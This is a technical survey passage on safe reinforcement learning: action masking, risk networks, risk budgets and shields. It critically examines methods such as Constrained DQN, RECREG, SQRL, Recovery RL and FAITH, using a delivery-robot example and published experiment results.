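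A limit also does not depend on how much the agent gains by taking a risk. If hurrying were worth only 9.21, the robot would still accept a 5% risk of falling for a gain of 0.01. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore combines a limit with a weight. Its controller discards actions above a risk threshold and ranks the others by a value that accounts for risk.

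### Masking the training target

An ordinary reward network is trained as if the agent could take any action in later states. If the program masks actions only when the agent acts, the network's values still include rewards that the mask will prevent the agent from collecting.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small decision problem. At the first fork, the agent can go down, which leads safely to a reward of 2, or up to a second fork. There, one path earns 3 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other safely earns 1.

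| Where the program applies the mask | Choice at the first fork | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | up | 3, by the unsafe path |
| Only when acting | up | 1 |
| When acting and in the target | down | 2 |

Without a mask in the target, going up has a value of 3, so the agent goes up. At the second fork, the mask blocks the unsafe path and leaves only the reward of 1. The solution is to take the maximum in the reward target only over permitted actions:

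y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), for a′ in permitted(s′)

Going up is then worth 1, and the agent correctly goes down.

Masking the target also corrects the delivery robot's earlier mistake of passing up a safe third route worth 8.4. If the limit blocks hurrying at M, the target for the long route drops from 8.55 to 8.28, so the robot takes the third route.

If the permitted actions in each state never change, masked Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning in a smaller decision problem, and the convergence proof for tabular Q-learning still applies. While the risk network is still learning, it keeps changing the mask, so the reward network has to keep adapting. The reward network also has to relearn some values if the designer changes the risk limit.

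### Constrained DQN

Kalweit and colleagues use the name "Constrained DQN" for their version of a DQN with this target. For each transition in a batch, the program determines which actions are permitted in the next state, computes the masked target and updates the network to reduce the squared error. It then moves the target network's weights slightly towards the current weights, instead of copying them at long intervals. The agent uses the same mask when it acts.

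Some constraints concern several steps, such as a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. For these, the network has further outputs that predict the cost over the next 1, 2, … H steps:

y₁ = c

y_h = c + J_{h−1}(s′, a*; θ⁻)

where J_{h−1} is the predicted cost over h − 1 steps, and a* is the permitted action with the highest Q in s′. This works like the fixed-horizon risk described earlier, except that it counts costs instead of estimating the probability of a single failure. The reward and cost estimates assume the same next action, and no discount factor distorts the count.

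A first test used tabular learning on an extended version of the forked problem, with up to ten tempting but unsafe branches. It compared masked learning with Q-learning that gave a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Masked learning needed 25% fewer samples with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. But the masked agent was given the unsafe states from the start, while the other agent had to enter them to find out. The savings therefore show how useful this prior knowledge is, and the test does not measure how quickly an agent can learn which states are unsafe.

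The main experiment was about changing lanes on a simulated motorway. The agent could stay in its lane or move left or right, while a simpler controller handled the speed and the distance to the car ahead. The reward was highest when the car drove at its desired speed. There were three constraints:

- Safety: a hand-written planner predicted the movement of nearby cars and blocked unsafe lane changes. The program also blocked lane changes that would take the car off the road.
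- Keeping right: the car had to move right if there was a gap of at least 10 seconds in both its own lane and the lane to the right. It could not move left without a reason.
- Comfort: the car could change lanes at most twice in ten seconds.

Only the comfort constraint was learned. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a network can learn to predict and prevent collisions.

All agents trained on the same 500,000 transitions, which Kalweit and colleagues had collected with random actions. Constrained DQN competed with three other methods:

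- A DQN with the mask only at execution.
- A DQN with penalties in the reward for changing lanes and for not driving on the right.
- A DQN with penalties for violations in the training loss.

For each of the two penalty methods, Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of weights. They chose the one with the fewest violations among those where the agent still changed lanes. Both methods also used the safety mask at execution.

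The agents were tested with 20 to 80 surrounding vehicles, and results were averaged over ten training runs. Only Constrained DQN met all constraints at every step, and it drove fast with the least variation between runs. The penalty methods either drove slowly or often violated the comfort and keep-right rules. The agent that used the mask only at execution never changed lanes.

The paper calls the penalties in the loss a Lagrangian method, but their weights stayed fixed during training. The experiment therefore doesn't compare masking with a multiplier that responds to violations.

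Kalweit and colleagues also trained Constrained DQN on recordings of real drivers on German motorways, containing about 20,000 transitions and 5,000 lane changes. In simulations with 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent performed as well as the one trained on simulated data, but the gap between them was larger with 50 or more vehicles.

### Many permitted risks

A limit on each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. In the earlier example with ten places, the risk network estimates each action's risk as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterward. A 5% limit therefore lets the robot hurry at all ten places, with a total risk of about 40%.

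The risk network could instead estimate risk under the policy the robot actually follows, which would reveal the 40%. But then the permitted actions and the policy depend on each other, which causes a problem in a convergence proof by Kalweit and colleagues.

The proof concerns policy iteration, which repeats two steps. The program first calculates the values and costs of the current policy. Then, in every state, it chooses the best action that would meet the constraint if the agent followed the current policy afterwards. Kalweit and colleagues claim that this process converges to the best deterministic policy that meets the constraint.

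The first inequality in the proof states that the current policy's value is no higher than that of the best permitted action. This is true if the current policy's own action is permitted, but the proof doesn't establish that. It shows only that the new policy's actions were permitted under the old one.

If each action is simply allowed or forbidden, it is enough to start with a policy that never violates the constraint. Every new policy then also consists of allowed actions. But the ten places show how the inequality can fail when the constraint tolerates some risk over several steps:

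1. The robot starts with a policy of taking care everywhere. Hurrying at any one place has a risk of 5%, so the limit permits it at all ten.
2. The new policy hurries everywhere, with a total risk of 40%. At the ninth place, hurrying now has a risk of 9.75%, because the robot will also hurry at the tenth. The limit therefore blocks the current policy's own action. If hurrying pays more, the current policy is worth more than the only permitted action, which contradicts the inequality.
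3. At the first eight places, the limit blocks both actions. If the robot takes the less risky action there, the next policy is to take care at nine places and hurry at the tenth. After that, the policy no longer changes.

The final policy meets the 5% limit, but it may not be the best. If hurrying brought the most reward at the first place, the robot should take its risk there. The proof also doesn't cover Q-learning with a neural network. Kalweit and colleagues leave further theoretical analysis to future work.

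### A limit of zero

Risks don't add up in this way if the limit is zero. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) uses such a limit for fast battery charging. A constraint network predicts the total amount by which the voltage will exceed 3.6 volts if charging continues as safely as possible. The agent may only choose charging currents for which this prediction is zero or less. If the predictions are exact, every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action, so the agent can always continue without a violation.

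Kandel and Moura add a safety margin q because the network makes errors while it learns. The program counts any voltage above 3.6 − q as a violation, so the network can learn about violations before the battery reaches the real limit. The margin depends on the network's recent training errors, which are the differences between its estimates and their targets, and it shrinks as those errors shrink. The method also allows for error distributions somewhat worse than the observed one. It measures the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

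In a simulated test, the agent charged a battery from 20% to 70%. Kandel and Moura did ten runs of 25 episodes each, using the mask and margin from the second episode of each run. Of the 240 protected exploratory episodes, three (1.25%) exceeded the voltage limit, which met the target of at most 2%. But even if the episodes were independent, the true rate could still be about 3%. An ordinary DQN with a penalty for high voltage violated the limit consistently, and six of its ten runs ended with a policy that didn't charge the battery at all.

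Kandel and Moura concede that training errors are not the same as errors in the predicted cost, so their theoretical guarantee doesn't apply exactly. A network's predictions can match its training targets and still be wrong. For example, the earlier robot estimated the risk of waiting at 0.3. Its target was also 0.3, so it had no training error, although the true risk was 0.

### SafeDQN for aircraft

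In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained two dueling networks to steer an aircraft through simulated traffic. Their method, SafeDQN, is different from the driving method of the same name. The goal network's reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −0.0001 for every other step. The safety network's reward is −1 for a collision and −0.5 for a conflict (coming too close to another aircraft).

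The agent has nine actions, which combine turning left, turning right or flying straight with speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed. It adds the two networks' values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. If that action's safety value is below a threshold, it tries the next best action, and so on. As published, the algorithm doesn't apply this check to random exploratory actions or include it in the training target.

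The safety values change during training, so a fixed threshold would be hard to choose. Wang and colleagues therefore use the average safety value of the nine actions in the current state as the threshold. At least one action always reaches the average, so the agent always has an action available.

This rule blocks every action that is riskier than average, but it sets no absolute limit on risk. If eight actions have a 30% risk of failure and the ninth is certain to fail, the average is about 38% and the rule permits all eight. If eight have a risk of 0.1% and the ninth 0.2%, the rule blocks the ninth although it is nearly harmless. When there are only two actions and their risks differ, the rule allows only the safer one, so the delivery robot would always take care, even if its owner accepted a 5% risk.

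Wang and colleagues tested the agents on 500 cases with five other aircraft on fixed routes and 500 cases with ten. In one pair of agents, the networks received information about all other aircraft and trained with a fixed number of routes. In the other pair, they received only the positions and speeds of the three nearest aircraft and trained with varying numbers of routes. With ten routes, the results were:

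| Agent | Collisions | Conflict rate | Target not reached in 1,000 steps | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, all aircraft | 15.0% | 5.52% | 0.0% | 203 |
| SafeDQN, all aircraft | 11.8% | 1.71% | 3.8% | 325 |
| DQN, three nearest | 11.8% | 3.69% | 0.0% | 217 |
| SafeDQN, three nearest | 2.0% | 1.02% | 1.8% | 316 |

For agents that observed the three nearest aircraft, SafeDQN reduced collisions from 59 to 10 in 500 cases, a far larger drop than chance would explain, but flights took 46% more steps on average. With five routes, collisions fell from 7.0% to 0.6%, and the average number of steps rose from 214 to 321.

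For the agents that saw all aircraft, collisions fell only from 15.0% to 11.8%, a small difference that might be due to chance. The second network therefore seems to have helped much more when the input left out distant traffic. Wang and colleagues didn't test two networks without the threshold, so the results don't show how much the mask contributed. SafeDQN's advantage in conflicts also shrank above 20 routes.

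An attacker can also use the safety network. Wang and colleagues used it to calculate small changes to the input that would lead the agent into danger. They made these changes only when the network rated one action much better than another. This caused as many collisions as attacking at every step, with only about a quarter as many attacks.

### When the limit blocks every action

With a limit of 2% and a risk network that estimates risk as if the robot will take the highest-reward actions afterwards, both routes at S have an estimated risk above the limit, so the delivery robot has no permitted action. A common solution is to take the action with the lowest estimated risk, as in Action-Conditioned Risk Gating and in Kandel and Moura's algorithm. The robot then takes the long route. At M, the limit blocks hurrying, so the robot takes care and never falls.

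However, the least risky action is not always safe. If its risk is 30%, the agent still takes it, even though this is far above the agent's limit. A test should therefore also count how often the agent had no permitted action. The training target also needs a rule for this case, such as using the value of the fallback action, because a maximum over actions that all have a value of minus infinity would make training impossible.

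The designer can also supply a fallback action. The assembly-line program replaces an impossible assignment with an action that does nothing. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that switches to adaptive cruise control if its program finds no safe lane change. Kalweit and colleagues assume that driving straight is always safe, so their safety mask always leaves at least one action. The safety of a fallback depends on the assumption behind it, since doing nothing may be harmless in a factory but is dangerous for an aircraft on a collision course.

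If the program replaces an action, it has to store the replacement in the replay buffer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the value network on the action that the agent executed. Suppose the robot chooses the short route, but the program sends it by the long one. If the buffer recorded the short route, the networks would learn that the short route leads to M and has the long route's risk.

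### Risk budgets

The designer can limit the risk of a whole episode by dividing the total limit among its steps. With ten places and a total limit of 5%, each action gets a limit of 0.5%. If the robot took a 0.5% risk at every place, its total risk would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. But hurrying has a 5% risk, which is above the limit for each action, so the robot never hurries and its total risk is zero.

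For a task without a fixed end, the limits have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give the example

ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

where ε is the total limit and ε_t is the limit at step t, counting from 0. For a total of 5%, the limit is 3.0% at the first step, 0.76% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth. An agent that needs to take a risk late in the episode can hardly do so.

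A more flexible program keeps track of the remaining risk budget. If the robot has a budget of 5% and survives an action with an immediate risk of 3%, it can still accept a risk of (0.05 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03), or about 2.1%. Goodall and Belardinelli warn against also subtracting the risk of possible later events, because the program would count that risk again at later steps. The agent's state must also include the remaining budget. Otherwise the reward network can't learn whether to use the budget now or save it.

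### RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, combines step-by-step limits with a backup policy. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating a safety rule. When the task policy proposes an action, a program called a shield estimates the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If the risk is below the limit for that step, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

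The safety rule can depend on what happened earlier. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, one rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single image doesn't show how many steps have passed. The tabular version of RECREG therefore adds a step counter, in the form of a finite automaton, to the agent's state so that the state satisfies the Markov condition.

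The values for the task policy follow a modified Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) if the limit permits a

Q(s, a) = 0 if it does not

When the shield rejects an action, the program moves that action's value towards 0. Otherwise, the task policy might keep proposing the same dangerous action. The program then updates the backup action's value using the observed outcome.

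Giving blocked actions a value of 0 discourages them only if all rewards are zero or positive. If each step has a reward of −1 and the best permitted action has a value of −5, a blocked action with a value of 0 looks better. The task policy then keeps proposing it, and the backup policy has to take over each time. Setting the values of blocked actions to minus infinity would avoid this.

When the shield blocks every action in a state, that state gets a value of 0, even if rewards are positive and the backup policy may still earn some there. For example, if taking care at M had a risk of 1% and the limit were 0.5%, M would get a value of 0, even though the backup policy would deliver 99% of parcels.

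Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the values converge in the tabular case. They also claim that the probability of a violation stays below ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε and the limits for all steps add up to no more than ε.

However, the proof appears to leave out the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first permits a task action. Suppose ε is 5%, with limits of 1% for the first step and 4% for the second. At the start, every action has a 4% risk of immediate failure, so the shield uses the backup policy. If the agent survives, it can continue without risk, but the task policy proposes an action with a 3.9% risk and the shield permits it. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.039, or about 7.7%. A correct bound adds the backup policy's initial risk to the sum of the limits, so the original claim holds if the backup policy is completely safe from the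 start.

RECREG also assumes that the agent can detect excessive risk within a fixed number of steps. This is plausible for a car that can no longer stop in time, because it will soon crash. But a robot that falls with probability 0.1% at every step is certain to fall eventually, and a 50-step check with a 5% limit would miss this because the risk over 50 steps is only 4.9%.

The method has three tabular versions. One uses known transition probabilities, one estimates them by counting, and one learns the risk directly with a form of Q-learning. For the counting version, the number of visits to each state-action pair needed to guarantee safety grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the horizon and ε′ the permitted error. With 100 states, a horizon of 50 steps and an error of 1%, this is 2.5 billion visits per pair, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The agent would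 have to make many of these visits without the guarantee.

In tests on small problems, RECREG came close to the required safety in almost all cases. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version with known probabilities with ProbShield, which lets the agent divide its remaining risk among the possible next states:

| Test | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
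|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned higher returns than ProbShield in all four tests. ProbShield should in theory find the best policy within the total limit, but its choices are more complicated and therefore harder to learn. Each method fell short of the required safety in one test, by no more than the reported uncertainty. The returns in the media streaming test are negative, so at least some of the rewards in that test don't meet the condition for convergence.

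For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with Dreamer-v3. The program uses the learned model to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy many times, and counts the violations. In Seaquest, RECREG scored higher than two other safe methods based on Dreamer-v3 and had a low rate of violations, averaged over five runs.

The Seaquest agent used a risk limit of 1% per step, in episodes that could last 27,000 steps. These limits add up to far more than 100%, so they don't guarantee any limit on the risk over a whole game. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the step limits freely gives up the formal guarantee. Dividing a total limit of 5% equally among the steps would allow about 0.0002% per step. To confirm such a low risk at 95% confidence, the program would have to simulate about 1.6 million futures without a violation before each action.

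## Training a risk network when failures are rare

A risk network learns from failures, and a safer agent produces fewer of them. If one transition in 1,000 is a failure, a random batch of 32 contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999³², or about 3%. If the agent becomes ten times safer, that probability falls to about 0.3%.

A low training loss is weak evidence that the risk network works. If failures make up one transition in 1,000, a network that outputs 0 for every action has an average squared error of only 0.001 on the cost signal.

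*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes how the problem of rare failures gets worse during training. ("Safety critic" is another name for a risk network.) As the policy improves, the batches contain more and more safe transitions, and the network forgets kinds of failure it had already learned to predict. Lipton and colleagues had found the same forgetting in an ordinary DQN.

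### Separate networks or a shared body

A designer can train a separate risk network or add a risk head to the reward network. With a risk head, the shared early layers learn from rewards, which are usually much more frequent than failures. If those layers already recognise stairs and wet floors, the risk head only has to learn how dangerous they are. The agent also needs only one pass through the shared layers to estimate both reward and risk.

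Layers shared between the reward and risk estimates may drop information that matters only for risk, such as the liquid level in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, which didn't affect the reward. The two losses also have different scales. If a typical error is 1 for the reward and 0.05 for the risk, the squared errors are 1 and 0.0025, so the reward loss counts 400 times as much unless the designer gives the risk loss a larger weight. Each reward update can also shift the risk estimates without any new evidence about danger. The main designs in this section keep the risk network separate from the network that estimates reward.

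Two heads can also predict two kinds of danger. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) train one head to predict collisions and the other to predict a continuous cost for coming close to obstacles or moving towards them. Neither head predicts reward. The second head can learn from near misses, which are more common than collisions.

### Squared error or cross-entropy

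If q is the network's estimate and y is the training target, the two usual losses are

squared error = (y − q)²

cross-entropy = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

Both are lowest on average when q equals the average target, so they lead to an estimate of 0.10 for the short route. They also work with bootstrapped targets between 0 and 1.

Cross-entropy can correct a confident mistake much more strongly than squared error. A risk network often ends in a sigmoid function, which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is 0.001 and the robot falls. With squared error, the gradient with respect to z is only about 0.002 in size, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. With cross-entropy, it is 0.999, about 500 times as large. Squared error doesn't have this weakness without a sigmoid, but the output can then be negative or greater than 1.

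Many designs use squared error anyway. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use it to train a network that predicts the probability of staying safe. They raise the sigmoid to a power, such as 4, so the network can represent tiny probabilities more easily. To output one in a million, an ordinary sigmoid needs an input of z = −13.8, while its fourth power needs only −3.4.

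Ju and colleagues use cross-entropy and don't bootstrap. After each episode, they label a state unsafe if a failure followed within a fixed number of steps. Unsafe states count for less the further away the failure was, because a distant failure is less certain to result from the current state. This weighting lowers the estimated risk. Suppose 10% of visits to a state lead to a failure 20 steps later, and the weight shrinks by 5% per step. The visits that led to a failure then have a weight of 0.36, and the network learns a risk of 3.8% instead of 10%.

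### Sampling failures more often

Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each. This keeps old failures in the training data, as with Lipton and colleagues' fear model.

Extra sampling distorts the estimates wherever the outcome of an action is random. If falls make up half of the sampled trips on the short route, the network learns a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.10. The correction is to multiply each example's loss by

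weight = share in the agent's experience / share in the batches

Weighting each fall by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each delivery by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the estimate back to 0.10. The correction in prioritised replay uses the same principle.

If the network learns from final labels rather than bootstrapped targets, the program can correct the network's output instead of the loss. For example, if failures make up 0.1% of experience and half of each batch, the program converts the output into odds, divides by 999 and converts the result back into a probability. An output of 0.5 then means a risk of 0.1%, and an output of 0.98 means a risk of about 5%. Without the correction, a 5% limit would block nearly every action. With bootstrapping, the distorted estimates also enter the targets for earlier states, so the program should apply the correction in the loss.

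The program has to count failures as they happen, because the share of failures in the buffers no longer matches the real failure rate. Suppose a robot fell on 100 of its first 1,000 short trips. If the buffers still hold all 100 falls but only 500 deliveries, the risk calculated from them is 17% instead of 10%.

Ju and colleagues' loss does not correct for the sampling ratio. A fixed ratio by itself makes the predicted probabilities wrong, although they hope the unsafe buffer will help keep the predictions calibrated. This does less harm in their method, which compares the output with an adjustable safety margin, than it would with a limit stated as a probability. Their unsafe labels can also become outdated. A state ten steps before a fall from the stairs may no longer be dangerous once the robot has learned to turn back, although the fall itself is still unsafe.

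### Why a minimum makes danger look smaller

A risk target based on the safest next action uses the lowest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to underestimate risk. Suppose four actions each have a true risk of 0.05 and the network estimates 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses 0.02. Similarly, deep Q-networks tend to overestimate rewards because their targets use the highest of several noisy estimates.

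Bootstrapping makes the error grow. Suppose the real risk is 5% and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.04 and 0.04. The minimum of four estimates is then 0.024 too low on average, so the target is about 0.026. One step further back, the same error brings the target close to 0.

Noise also affects which actions the agent chooses when the target contains no minimum. With a limit of 0.04, the agent should block all four actions, but it permits the two whose estimates happen to be low. The permitted actions are therefore riskier on average than their estimates suggest.

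One remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights. Suppose that a second network estimates the four risks at 0.06, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.04. The program can combine the two sets in several ways:

| Method | Target (true risk 0.05) |
|---|---|
| Minimum from the first network | 0.02 |
| Average the networks, then take the minimum | 0.035 |
| Take the higher estimate for each action, then the minimum | 0.04 |
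| First network chooses, second network values | 0.06 |

Averaging the estimates reduces noise but leaves some downward bias. Taking the highest estimate counteracts the bias, but with many networks it makes the estimate too high. Leng and colleagues used the higher of two estimates for their simulated cars. Ju and colleagues average only the most pessimistic members of their ensemble, which is less extreme than using the single most pessimistic one.

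The last row applies the idea of Double DQN to risk. If the two networks' errors are independent, the target is right on average when all four actions are equally risky. When their risks differ, the first network sometimes chooses an action that isn't the safest, so the target is slightly too high on average, which is safer than underestimating the risk. If the second network is a delayed copy of the first, as in Double DQN, some of the downward bias remains.

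None of these methods can supply missing evidence. If the robot has never fallen on a certain staircase, all the networks may rate that staircase as safe. A third approach is to deliberately overestimate the risk, especially for actions with little data.

### Practising where failures are cheap

In Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), which Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2020, the agent first learns an easier task in a practice environment where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. These failures are used to train the risk network before the agent starts learning the real task. The designer only has to provide a detector for failures, such as a fallen robot or a dropped object.

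During practice, the agent alternates between the free exploration and risk-limited episodes described earlier. Soft Actor-Critic trains its policy on the practice reward. In the risk-limited episodes, the agent prefers actions just below the risk limit, because their outcomes reveal the most about where danger begins. The program stores these episodes in a small separate buffer and trains the risk network on them, using a squared-error loss and a target network.

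On the real task, the policy proposes several actions, and the program discards those whose estimated risk is above the limit. The agent picks one of the rest at random, favoring actions that are more probable under the policy. If none remains, it takes the proposed action with the lowest estimated risk. The program also trains the policy to propose fewer risky actions by adjusting a multiplier. The designer has to choose the risk limit and the risk discount factor during practice, since testing different values on the real task would be unsafe.

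Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- In the first, an agent with unsteady movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. It fell into a pit in about 1% of episodes while learning.
- In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and ordinary Soft Actor-Critic about three times as often.
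- In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube further than in practice. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but Soft Actor-Critic rotated it better.

These rates leave out failures during practice, so they measure the benefit to the second task, not the total number of failures needed to learn it.

The choice at the bridge resembles the delivery robot's choice between a short and a long route. With a risk limit of 0.05, the agent took the long route, and with a limit of 0.2 it went between the pits.

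The paper also proves that the discounted risk of failure stays below the limit while the agent learns the real task. The proof makes four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues don't claim to meet in their experiments:

- The risk network is exact.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the limit.
- The practice data cover every state and action that occurs in the real task.
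- Every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state.

The second assumption excludes small risks, which are the hardest to learn. With a limit of 5%, it excludes hurrying at M, where the risk is exactly 5%. The formal version of the fourth assumption only requires that an action can lead to a safe state, not that it always does. The delivery robot's short route meets this condition even though it ends in a fall one time in ten.

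### Handing control to a second policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains a task policy to maximise reward and a recovery policy to minimise the estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action with a risk above the limit, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

Before learning the task, the program trains the risk network and the recovery policy on recorded failures. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by placing the agent in different spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't need to show the task being completed. The program then trains the task policy on new experience, which it also uses to keep updating the risk network and the recovery policy.

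When the recovery policy takes over, the program makes two records. The risk network's record contains the action the agent executed, as it should whenever a program replaces an action. The task policy's record contains the action that policy proposed and what happened after the takeover. If the delivery robot's task policy proposes the short route but the recovery policy sends the robot by the long one, the task policy learns that proposing the short route yields only the long route's reward. When Thananjeyan and colleagues used the executed action in both records, the agent rarely completed its task.

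They tested the method on six simulated tasks: four in navigation and two that involved picking up a block without toppling others. They measured performance as

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

over the whole of training. The ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as for the next best method. On a real surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it was three times as high, though with only three runs. SQRL was among the competing methods in simulation and used the same pretrained risk network, so the difference came from how the agent used the estimates.

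The ratio doesn't show how many failures occurred. An agent with 100 successes and 10 failures scores 9.2, while one with 1,000 successes and 100 failures scores 9.9. Thananjeyan and colleagues also show the counts separately for one of the block tasks, where the version whose recovery policy plans with a learned model had the most successes and the fewest failures. A recovery policy without a model did much worse on the block tasks.

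In the same task, performance dropped sharply without pretraining, but only a little when the risk network and recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. The experiments used 20,000 recorded transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good results. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred. The risk network had therefore detected the risk, but the recovery policy took over too late or couldn't prevent the failure.

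Chen and Nan add a middle stage in which their program slightly corrects moderately risky actions. It leaves low-risk actions alone and hands control to a recovery policy only when a collision is likely. The original task policy stays unchanged. When a simulated robot arm had to reach past an obstacle, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 70% to 0 in 100 episodes. In the larger of two mazes, it fell only from 65% to 41%.

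### Estimates that are high on purpose

A program can raise the risk estimates for unfamiliar actions by adding a term to the loss:

κ × (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the policy's own actions)

where κ sets the strength. Training lowers this term by raising the estimates for actions that the policy would choose but that are rare in the data. For actions that are common in both, the two parts largely cancel, and the ordinary loss keeps the estimates close to the observed outcomes.

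In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately overestimate the risk of failure to make exploration safer. They prove an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds, with high probability, at every stage of training, and that learning is eventually no slower than in standard reinforcement learning. They report good results on navigation, manipulation and walking tasks.

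High estimates limit failures only if they are at least as high as the true risk in every state the agent visits. The policy also has to change gradually, because the estimates describe the behaviour that produced the data. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that the training objective makes the estimates high only on average across states and actions. Suppose two actions have true risks of 0.05 and 0.10 and estimates of 0.20 and 0.02. The average estimate of 0.11 is above the average risk of 0.075, but a limit of 0.05 blocks the safer action and permits the more dangerous one.

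### Learning about danger without failures

Two designs from 2026 reduce the need for failures by using a signal that is available at every step.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a harm function h(s), which is negative in safe states and positive after a violation. For a humanoid robot near a protected area, it measures how far any part of the body extends into the area. The risk network predicts the highest harm on the path ahead, so it can learn from near misses, like the networks trained on safety margins. Its training target is

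y = (1 − γ_h) h(s) + γ_h max( h(s), Q_h(s′, μ(s′)) )

where μ is a backup policy trained to choose the least harmful action. The current risk network trains the backup policy and a delayed copy values its choice, so the two roles are partly separate, as in Double DQN.

Discounting can hide distant violations here too. Suppose h is −1 until an unavoidable violation, where h = 1. With γ_h = 0.99, an action's value is negative if the violation is at least 69 steps away, so the action looks safe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that discounting and learning errors leave the method without a formal guarantee.

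A further network, the filter, changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm below zero. If no action achieves this, the filter minimizes the predicted harm. The task policy learns with the filter switched on, so it can adapt to the corrections. The risk network, backup policy and filter learn from a large replay buffer that retains old violations. The backup policy also controls the robot in some training episodes, to test whether its actions are as safe as the risk network predicts. Without these episodes, the share of safe test runs in a simple braking task fell from 100% to 84%.

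The table shows the humanoid's results in 4,096 simulated test episodes per task. The second task starts with a push to the robot. The barrier filter, a standard method that uses a simplified model of the robot, is at its most cautious setting.

| Method | Violations, walking | Return, walking | Violations, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 804 | 2,428 | 3,214 | 123 |
| Barrier filter | 2 | 2,094 | 634 | 116 |
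| FAITH | 2 | 2,365 | 596 | 80 |

The violation counts are calculated from the published percentages. In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the barrier filter and earned more reward. In the push task, its advantage of 38 violations could easily be due to chance, and its return was much lower, partly because the robot would let itself fall to stay out of the protected area. All these violations occurred after training, so they don't show how many violations it took to train the robot. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real humanoid but didn't measure failure rates.

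Probabilistic option shielding, the method of Ascari and colleagues, gets its signal from written rules. In a simulated city, for example, a move is unsafe if it leads to a square with a pedestrian. The rules assess only the next step, while the agent chooses among options, such as driving to the next crossing in some direction. A risk network therefore learns the probability that the whole option is safe:

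y = p(s, a) × [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(s′, o) ]

Here p(s, a) is the probability, given by the rules, that the next step is safe, β(s′) is the probability that option o ends in s′, and P(s′, o) is the estimated safety of the rest of the option. If an option has three steps that are each 99% safe, its safety is 0.99³, or about 97%. These values don't depend on which options the agent prefers, so old data remain usable when its policy changes.

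The agent multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, if two options have probabilities of 60% and 40% and safety values of 0.5 and 1, their new probabilities are about 43% and 57%. The agent therefore chooses dangerous options less often, but it rules them out only if their safety is 0.

Ascari and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps, with ten runs per method. On the larger of two maps, an agent with a pretrained risk network had almost no violations while learning the task. When the risk network learned alongside the policy, the agent had 87% fewer violations than one that chose options without protection, and 83% fewer than one with an adjustable multiplier. The multiplier agent had about 770 violations in tuning runs, so an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130. Some other agents had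 few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move regardless of the move it chose, so it could slide into pedestrians. The pretrained version had 98% fewer violations than a shield that checked only the next step, and the version that learned during training had 75% fewer.

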